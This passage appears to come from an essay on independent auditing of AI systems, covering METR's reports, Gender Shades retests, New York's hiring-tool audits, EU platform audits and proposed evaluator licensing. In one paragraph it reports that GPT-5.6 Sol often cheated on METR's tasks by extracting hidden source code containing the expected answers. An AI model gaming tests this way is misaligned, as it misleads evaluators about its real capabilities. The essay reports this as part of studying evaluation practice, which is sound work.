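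OpenAI has so far treated METR better than their contract requires. A less well-known tester can't rely on the same treatment, because blocking its report would attract less attention. An informal understanding may also lapse when the employee who agreed to it changes jobs.

### How METR reports redactions

After METR evaluated GPT-5, its staff member Lucas Sato wrote in a comment on the web forum LessWrong that METR had removed details of its "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had given OpenAI. None of these omissions affected the conclusions. The list is helpful, but it belongs in the report, because few readers will look for it in the comments.

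METR was more systematic in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). In this case Anthropic had redacted its own report, and METR, which had read the full text, judged the redactions by four criteria:

- how much Anthropic had removed, and of what kind
- whether its stated reasons were correct
- whether it had struck a reasonable balance between its own legitimate interests and the public's
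- whether any hidden passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

Anthropic made five redactions and attributed four of them to intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained no intellectual property and was only commercially sensitive. The fifth was labelled "public safety", which METR thought should have included operational security too. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Still, it judged that none of the five redacted passages would have much improved the public's understanding of the risk.

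These are small complaints, which makes the overall approval more believable. A tester could apply the same four criteria to cuts that a company makes in the tester's own report. But readers have to know that the tester was free to object. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report from February, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and could also veto the whole review. It did neither, and METR would have been able to tell readers about any redactions. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. (Anthropic did drop it for METR's later work inside the company, but then redacted much more.)

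The same review is a good model for handling corrections. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two final versions, one about the risk report as it stood and one that took account of the changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published both, with an appendix on the differences.

One difference concerned a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company had written that none of them thought Claude Opus 4.6 met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. If METR had published only the second version, readers might not have found out that Anthropic had overstated its evidence.

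Under METR's confidentiality policy, when staff comment on AI companies outside their reports, they should rely on public information. They should also avoid broad claims that no company's models can yet do something, except in official communication. An offhand remark from someone who tests unreleased models could easily reveal confidential information. But this rule means that the public can learn of a tester's concerns only through the formal report, so the terms for that report matter more.

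### What a usable report contains

Suppose the teenage-user body ran 3,000 different scenarios once each and found one failure. Its report could present the result like this (all details are illustrative):

- **Claim:** Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations contain method information or discouragement from seeking help.
- **Boundary:** One dated version of the phone app, with teenage account settings, in English, in typed conversations of up to 50 turns.
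- **Evidence:** One failure in 3,000 simulated conversations, which two graders confirmed. The graders also caught 80 of 100 planted failures.
- **Uncertainty:** The true rate could be as high as about 0.2%, after allowing for failures that the graders missed.
- **Not assessed:** Voice chats, other languages, what teenagers do afterwards, and the developer's own records, which it declined to share.
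- **Result:** Insufficient evidence to support the claim or reject it.

Kalkar and colleagues would add a description of any conflicting results and, for each serious fault, of the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. Here that evidence could be 3,750 new scenarios without a failure.

A tester that finds insufficient evidence after months of work may be disappointed and want to report the most interesting figure instead. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it published all three of its estimates of the model's time horizon and told readers that none was a robust measurement. The time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more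 than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Testers should also report separately whether a claim is true and whether the company has shown that it is. METR's review of the February risk report rates each claim on the reasoning behind it, how clearly Anthropic presented the evidence, and whether METR agrees. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. A single "pass" would have hidden the weakness of Anthropic's case. In the case of social harms, a chatbot may treat teenagers well even though its developer has never tested this properly,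 and parents would want to know both.

The company may also quote the report in its advertising. "Independent testers found insufficient evidence of harm" sounds like praise, even if the testers examined only five conversations. The testing organisation should therefore write its own short summary, and any contract should forbid the company to quote the result without stating the limits of the test.

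### Who receives which version

A single public report has to leave out whatever anyone has good reason to keep secret. Kalkar and colleagues propose tiers instead:

1. The tested company and the body that oversees evaluators receive the full report and record. A regulator or court receives them too if it has to enforce a correction.
2. Anyone settling a dispute receives the parts that concern it.
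3. When an evaluation uses information from both a developer and a deployer, each receives the findings about its own system without the other's secrets.
4. Standards bodies and policymakers receive anonymous results pooled from many evaluations.
5. The public receives a statement in a fixed format, which sets out the boundary, the overall result and the limitations.

The third tier would be particularly useful for social harms. A school that uses a tutoring app built on the tested model needs to know how often that app fails with its own instructions and filters in place. The school doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model, so protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold all results from it.

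The last tier is the weakest part of the plan, because a short statement doesn't let other researchers check the work. That may be unavoidable when the evidence is instructions for making a pathogen. In the teenage-user case, the test conversations are simulated and contain no real child's private information, so the body could publish its grading rules, its counts and most of the failed conversations. It should withhold any message that gets the AI to describe suicide methods, along with the scenarios it is saving for a retest.

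Kalkar and colleagues also want the company to have a fixed opportunity to respond to the final findings, either by correcting the fault or explaining why it disputes them. The evaluator then retests and checks that the correction hasn't caused new problems. If the two sides still disagree on a technical point, a panel that took no part in the first evaluation gives an opinion, and any unresolved disagreement stays visible in the record. The teenage-user body has no official overseer to arrange this, but it could agree on a university department to hold the full record and give a second opinion.

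### Whether publication changes products

The best evidence that publication changes products is the follow-up to *Gender Shades*. Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii in May 2017 and named the companies when they published in February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 on the same photographs of politicians and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The gap in the table is the difference in error rates between the groups that each product classified worst and best.

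| Company | Named in 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (points) | Gap, 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions, and accuracy had improved most for dark-skinned women, the group with the highest error rates. The two unnamed companies still had gaps about as wide as the named companies had at the start. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates, so the improvements were probably not a coincidence.

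The comparison still can't show how much of the improvement was due to publicity. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The researchers also chose Amazon because police forces used its technology and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the first study, and five companies are too few to average out differences between companies.

Companies can also measure their progress differently from independent testers. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for dark-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. Without an independent retest, the public would have had only IBM's figure.

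A more serious limit is that a company may fix only the fault that the audit made public. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities in October 2019. By then, researchers had publicly audited Microsoft and Amazon for gender classification, but not Clarifai. In gender classification, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. In age estimation, the gap was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, and 11 for Clarifai, whose age estimates were poor for everyone.

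Amazon had the widest gap of the five in 2018 and almost none a year after the follow-up named it, which suggests that naming a company worked a second time. The photographs were different, though, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The age results are a warning for the teenage-user body. If it publishes only a rate for self-harm, the developer may fix those conversations but not the ones about eating disorders. The body could change the subject of its tests from year to year and announce the change only after testing.

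Chatbot companies have also disputed outside findings. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders, compared with 52 for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that the group had used the API, which lacks some of the app's safeguards, and that the results didn't reflect improvements made in early October.

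Both objections concern the evaluation boundary and have some merit, although Transluce's later comparison of apps with APIs gives little support to the first. The group's comparison also has a weakness, because a difference of 11 answers in 120 could be due to chance. Someone could have settled most of the argument by running the same prompts on the updated app, as Raji and Buolamwini did when they retested updated facial analysis systems on the same set of faces.

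### Publishing at once or waiting

The standard compromise on timing in software security is for the tester to tell the company privately, give it a fixed period to fix the flaw, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally allows 90 days. *Gender Shades* followed a similar procedure. The researchers sent the companies their paper, without company names, on 19 December 2017, and the New York Times reported the results on 9 February. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Seven weeks' notice was therefore too short for any of them to finish, and Microsoft and Megvii released their fixes months after the publicity.

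Testers have strong reasons to delay publishing findings about weapons risks. If a tester finds a way to make a model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, nobody else may know about it yet, and publishing it could cause the harm the tester fears. A warning would do little to help the public, because people can't protect themselves from a pathogen someone else grows by closing their own accounts. The tester should tell the company and the government quickly, wait for the fix before publishing, and perhaps never publish the method.

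When a harm is already reaching users, delaying publication exposes more of them to it from the first day. At the earlier illustrative figures of 3 failures per 1,000 conversations and 2 million conversations a year, about 16 conversations go wrong every day, which adds up to about 490 over a 30-day delay and 1,480 over a 90-day one. Parents and schools could act on a warning immediately, and publishing a failure rate does not give attackers a method to copy.

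Whether to disclose a finding depends on whether it would be more useful to people who could cause the harm or to people who could avoid it. This doesn't always match the division between safety testing and testing for social harms. Publishing a trick that makes an image generator produce sexual pictures of real people would help abusers, so it calls for the same caution as publishing a weapons recipe, even though the harm is social. If safety testers find that criminals are already using a model to break into hospitals' computers, the hospitals need to know soon.

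The teenage-user body can divide its report accordingly. On the first day, it should give the developer every message that produced method information and ask for an immediate stopgap. It can allow two weeks for corrections, then publish the failure rate, a plain warning and the developer's reply, whether or not the fix is ready. It can keep the exact messages private for longer and let vetted researchers request them.

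An early warning can also do harm if teenagers respond by switching from a general assistant to a companion chatbot, a type that did much worse in Brewster and colleagues' tests. The testing body should therefore test several companies' products before it publishes, as *Gender Shades* did, and print a crisis-line number beside the results.

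## Laws, licences and accreditation

The companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products although no law required them to be tested or to act on the results. Few companies face as much publicity as these did, so some lawmakers have made outside audits compulsory. Two laws on social harms, New York City's on hiring tools and the European Union's on very large online platforms, have been in force long enough to show results. Under both, the company picks and pays its own auditor. Most published results are favourable, but there are good reasons not to trust them.

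### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants or employees up for promotion. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The audit centres on the *impact ratio*. The auditor divides each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward) by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passes 25% of men and 15% of women, the impact ratio for women is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. American regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the "four-fifths rule", under which they look more closely at a hiring process for possible discrimination if the ratio is below 0.8. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the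 median.

Auditors calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The combined ratios can reveal gaps that the separate ones hide, but a single selection can change them a lot when a group is small. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an invented example with 2,571 applicants. Women do almost as well as men (0.979), and no racial group falls below 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789, just under the four-fifths line. Only 17 of them applied, and the tool selected seven. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule allows auditors to leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which here means fewer than 52 people. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could work out the missing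 ratio.

A good impact ratio does not show that a hiring tool works or that it treats all groups fairly. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.0 for every large group but be useless to the employer. Comparing the share of each group that scores above the median can also mislead, because two groups may have equal shares while almost nobody from one of them is in the top 5% whom the employer interviews. The required calculations cover race and sex but not age or disability.

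The law leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. The city doesn't approve auditors, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), and the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. Auditors can't have helped to build the tool, and they can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit. Like the AEF-1 checklist, these rules don't cover a job that the auditor takes with the employer or the vendor afterwards.

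### The missing reports

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers in autumn 2023. They searched for the required documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law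 didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, so the law had some effect, but it isn't known whether applicants are better off.

Only 9 of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In a companion study, however, people in the audit industry said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market break that rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

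Employers have a reason to keep a bad result private. A posted ratio of 0.6 is evidence for anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than the fine for a single violation, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. *Null Compliance* describes one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but it can't prove that employers are hiding bad results. Its sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the findings may not hold for warehouse or restaurant work.

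### The comptroller's review

The city relied mostly on complaints to find violations. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined this system from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. One caller received advice to send the complaint to the employer suspected of breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm sells bias audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

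The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, some of them concerning the auditors' independence, data or methods. The department denies that there is evidence of widespread non-compliance, but its review probably wasn't thorough, given how much more the comptroller's staff found. Neither review covered employers that had published no report.

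The department agreed to 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It refused to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Job seekers are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, so most of the missing reports will probably never appear.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires every very large online platform and search engine to be audited at least once a year. The company hires and pays the auditor and publishes the report. Auditors must check, among other things, whether the company has assessed and reduced "systemic risks", which include harm to public health and fundamental rights.

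Three accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the Digital Services Act, as Albert (2025) found in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Many of the audit firms already did business with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*.

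KPMG (2026) calculates that positive audit opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments. The three categories add up to 100% in both years, so the figures apparently exclude any duty on which the auditor gave no opinion.

In the first round of DSA audits, the auditors provided the least information where the regulator had most reason to worry. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the main systemic-risk duties because the European Commission was already investigating those platforms. They argued that the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025), which is based on most of the first reports, finds no legal basis for this. EY skipped 14 provisions in its Facebook audit, including the duty to protect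 minors.

Holznagel also criticises the auditors for not interpreting the law. EY's contract with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, so EY used Meta's own definitions. For example, the law requires platforms to act on certain complaints in a "timely" way, which Meta had defined as 72 hours. The equivalent in the teenage-user case would be to let the developer define "discouragement from seeking help" and then check only that it had followed its definition. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give any opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

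The audit reports did reveal some useful facts about the companies' internal rules. For instance, Facebook acts against users who "frequently" post illegal content only after seven infringements in a year, and then blocks them for 24 hours. Readers may find this rule far too lenient, but they couldn't have known about it before the audits.

FTI Consulting's audit of X shows that the law allows tougher audits. FTI gave its opinion despite the Commission's open investigation, and it was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on the systemic-risk duties. In one case, X claimed to have done a separate assessment of its data-related risks but never produced it. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. Albert suspects that X chose BDO because it expected BDO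 to give no opinion on them.

Replacing a negative opinion with no opinion also removes it from figures like KPMG's, which makes the overall record look better. X may simply have complied less well than the other platforms, but it chose both the auditor that criticised it and the next one, which gave no opinion.

### The newer rules

American lawmakers turned their attention to AI developers in 2026. Several of their laws and bills rely on government-approved independent verification organisations (IVOs). The American rows in this table are based on Kalkar and colleagues' summary of the position in October 2026.

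| Rule | Who must undergo testing | For which risks | Who approves the tester | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Nobody | Safety and other risks, mainly of models | The state's Government Operations Agency | IVOs need approval by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Nobody, but AI auditors must register | Not specified | The same agency | Registration by 2029 |
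| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Large frontier developers, every year | Catastrophic risks only | No named authority; auditors must be competent and financially independent | 2028 |
| Connecticut's pilot (enacted) | Nobody; companies volunteer their systems | Risks and harms that the state defines | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five IVOs | Enacted in May 2026 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Catastrophic risks only | The US Department of Commerce | Not yet law |
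| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Systemic" risks | No approval yet; the EU's AI Office plans to score evaluators | Duties since August 2025; no date for the scores |

Kalkar and colleagues list eight American measures. The other three are a Virginia study of whether IVOs would be useful, an Ohio bill for voluntary licences, and a federal discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The Illinois law, the FRONTIER AI Act and the federal draft are the only measures limited to catastrophic risk, and the only ones that provide for regular audits of frontier developers or their models. The measures with a wider scope are voluntary, or only register auditors or commission a study, so none of the eight would require a developer to test how its chatbot responds to suicidal teenagers.

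The European rules are somewhat broader, since the Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk alongside weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations its plan for scoring evaluators. The scores would cover evaluators' qualifications and their independence from the developer's management, money and operations.

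Separate scores could be more informative than a licence, because an evaluator may be highly skilled and still depend on the company it tests. The AI Office says the plan is its current view and may change. Illinois has less in place. Its law requires "competent" auditors, but no authority approves them, so the developer is the first to judge who is competent.

### Checking the evaluators

New York's experience suggests that auditors need oversight too. Kalkar and colleagues propose a body, which could be a government agency or a private organisation, that would approve IVOs and review their work but never evaluate AI systems itself. ABET, the nonprofit that accredits American engineering degrees, is a precedent for a private body. It has published criteria, expert reviewers and formal appeals.

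The oversight body would approve an evaluator for a particular type of work. An organisation qualified to test AI tutors in classrooms would not automatically be allowed to test a company's defences against hackers. If no single organisation had all the skills, several could work together, with one accountable for the result. Approval by type of work would let the teenage-user body apply to test chatbots used by minors without building the secure facilities that a bioweapons tester needs.

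Individual evaluators would take *proficiency tests*, as forensic laboratory staff do. The organisers know the right answer and compare it with what the analyst reports. They can also slip test cases into ordinary work, so that analysts don't know when they are being tested. For hiring tools, an overseer could send every auditor the same applicant records, with a known gap between two groups, and see who finds it. For chatbots, the overseer could send testers saved conversations with planted failures.

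Proficiency tests show whether people can apply a method, but not whether the method is sound. An auditor could calculate every impact ratio correctly and still miss that a group is absent from the top 5% of scores. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want research and measurement institutes to test the methods too. In forensic science, "scientific foundation reviews" do this by examining the evidence that a technique works and the conditions that affect how well it works.

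The third check is *inspection of past evaluations*. The overseer would examine some at random, along with high-stakes cases and those that had drawn credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. If the evidence didn't support a conclusion, the evaluator would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense.

The comptroller's review in New York was a rough version of such an inspection, and it shows that inspectors need to be competent too. The city department had a formal enforcement workbook and could have consulted the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper, it didn't use the workbook or consult the office when it judged the 32 audits.

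Finally, the overseer could *withdraw approval*. After serious or repeated faults, an evaluator could not take new work and the overseer would review its status. An evaluator that leaked a company's secrets could also lose its approval. Ohio's bill contains a similar power, which would apply if a licence holder lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The threat is credible only if other evaluators can take over the work. If three firms did 17 of every 19 evaluations, as in Europe's first round, an overseer would hesitate to remove one.

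Kalkar and colleagues would also ban IVOs from selling advice or repairs to companies they evaluate. American law already bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. Depending on its wording, the proposed ban could force Apollo Research to choose between evaluating a developer and selling it monitoring tools.

Most of this system doesn't exist yet, and there is no agreement on what an AI evaluator must know or who should certify that knowledge. International standards offer a partial start. ISO/IEC 42006, for example, sets requirements for bodies that certify how an organisation manages AI, but an organisation can manage AI well without anyone having tested how a particular chatbot behaves. Kalkar and colleagues would begin with what an overseer can verify now, such as technical skill, subject knowledge and written quality controls, and add requirements as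 the science improves.

### Extending the system to everyday harms

The paper argues more broadly that IVOs should examine everyday harms as well as catastrophic ones. Kalkar and colleagues think current designs confuse whom to evaluate with who needs the results. An audit of bioweapons risk may help a developer decide whether to release its model, but it won't show whether a tutoring app built on that model works for a school's pupils. Many other organisations need such results too, since 91% of North American respondents in one survey said their organisations used AI in at least one business function.

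They also argue that it matters which part of the system lawmakers build first. If they build it around frontier developers, the money will go towards training people and validating methods for catastrophic risks. Extending it to schools and hospitals later would mean changing institutions designed for something else. In the meantime, harms that are already common would go unexamined because they don't count as catastrophes.

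An IVO with experience in education would evaluate the tutoring app. The IVO would only supply evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide how to act on it. This division would limit the evaluators' power, because lawmakers would choose which risks deserve regulation.

The argument is convincing about the need but less so about feasibility. New York and the EU have already tried compulsory audits of social harms, with poor results. Both systems let the company choose its auditor, and neither had an overseer that reliably inspected the audits, so their failures don't refute the proposal. But nobody has yet shown that the full system would work, and it depends on several new institutions at once.

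Another problem is that there are only a few frontier developers but a very large number of employers, schools and hospitals that use AI. The existing evaluators couldn't test all their systems, even with generous funding. Lawmakers would do better to start with a few uses where the harm is severe and people can't easily protect themselves, such as chatbots for minors or software that accuses benefit claimants of fraud. Respondents to a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite similarly thought IVOs were useful mainly where harm could be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak. They rated a combination of IVOs and other safeguards at least as highly as IVOs alone.

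Connecticut's pilot comes closest to this approach, because it covers whole systems and harms that the state defines. It also offers verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but it could hurt the people the scheme is meant to protect. Suppose an evaluator approved a chatbot after testing 10-turn conversations, and a family sued over what the chatbot wrote to their child in the fortieth turn. The company could present the approval in court, and the family would have to explain why it didn't cover that conversation.

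### Voluntary tests as a substitute for rules

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think voluntary evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that finding a dangerous ability protects nobody unless a law makes the company act on the result. In their view, the evaluations also make the industry look supervised and draw money and staff away from campaigns for binding rules. They also object that outsiders have to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe.

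Kalkar and colleagues, who support evaluation, worry that the voluntary White House accord endorses self-regulation and could undermine independent verification organisations (IVOs). California's new law sets up a system for approving IVOs but doesn't require any company to use one.

The federal discussion draft is the clearest example of giving up other rules in exchange for evaluation. It provides for audits of frontier models twice a year, but only for catastrophic risks, and it would override some state laws on AI. Depending on which laws those are, people could lose protection against unfair decisions, which the audits wouldn't cover. The draft would also protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a company's customers would have little recourse against a careless evaluator.

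Voluntary testing doesn't always prevent binding rules. It was already well established when Illinois made audits compulsory in July 2026. It can even make such rules easier to pass, because lawmakers can hardly require an audit that nobody knows how to do. American drug regulation also developed in stages, and manufacturers didn't have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Nor is it evaluators who put the burden of proof on the public, because without a law a company can release a model without proving anything, whether or not anyone tests it. However, this evidence doesn't show what lawmakers would have done without the voluntary evaluations.

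A test for social harms can have legal consequences without a new AI law, because discrimination is already illegal. Employers in New York presumably worry about posting a bad impact ratio because it could have consequences. The objection is therefore strongest against schemes that give a company legal protection in return for a voluntary test, or that replace existing rules, and much weaker against testing itself.

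An evaluator can reduce the danger itself. The teenage-user body, for example, could refuse to issue certificates, state in each report that the findings don't show compliance with any law, and give its evidence to lawmakers who want to make developers fix such faults.

### Small and critical auditors

Licensing may also shut out the auditors who are most willing to criticise. An approved evaluator needs secure systems, insurance and careful records. If these cost an illustrative $150,000 a year, they would take up 5% of the teenage-user body's $3 million budget but a negligible share of a global consultancy's. A licensing authority could exclude people for political reasons too. The British government has already told its own institute not to focus on bias, and a government with similar views could write criteria that no bias auditor would meet.

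While the Commission was still writing the rules for Article 37, *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, a joint statement by AlgorithmWatch and the research group AI Forensics, raised the question of who would audit the auditors. Three firms then carried out almost all of the first round of audits.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the cost of meeting the quality requirements. A small evaluator could use detailed protocols and declarations of interest instead of a compliance department, and could specialise in one type of work or join a larger group as a subcontractor. Grants from the pooled fund would also help newcomers. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a federal clearinghouse also combines accreditation with funding for newcomers.

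Political exclusion is harder to prevent. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the overseer may need protection from political shifts, perhaps by standing outside government. That would help, but large evaluators could gain influence over a private overseer too. In either case, published criteria and a right of appeal would let a rejected applicant show that it met the requirements.

Experience so far suggests that licensing holds critical auditors back less than companies' freedom to choose who audits them. New York requires no approval, but this hasn't produced many critical auditors. In the EU, auditors have to show expertise, but a platform can hire the one it wants without a regulator's permission. FTI Consulting lost X's next audit because X hired another auditor, not because anyone revoked FTI's licence. A committee that assigned audits could give critical auditors work that no company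 would.

No one should need a licence to test a product and publish the results. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had no official approval for *Gender Shades*, and neither did the journalists who investigated Rotterdam's welfare model. A licence should only determine whose findings can satisfy a legal requirement. A register of auditors does little harm if it covers only people who sell audits, but it would do a great deal of harm if it included journalists and academics.

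Unlicensed testers could also help check the licensed ones, because the proposed overseer would inspect evaluations that drew credible complaints. If an approved evaluator passed the chatbot after a few short conversations, the teenage-user body could run its own 50-turn tests and report any failures to the overseer.
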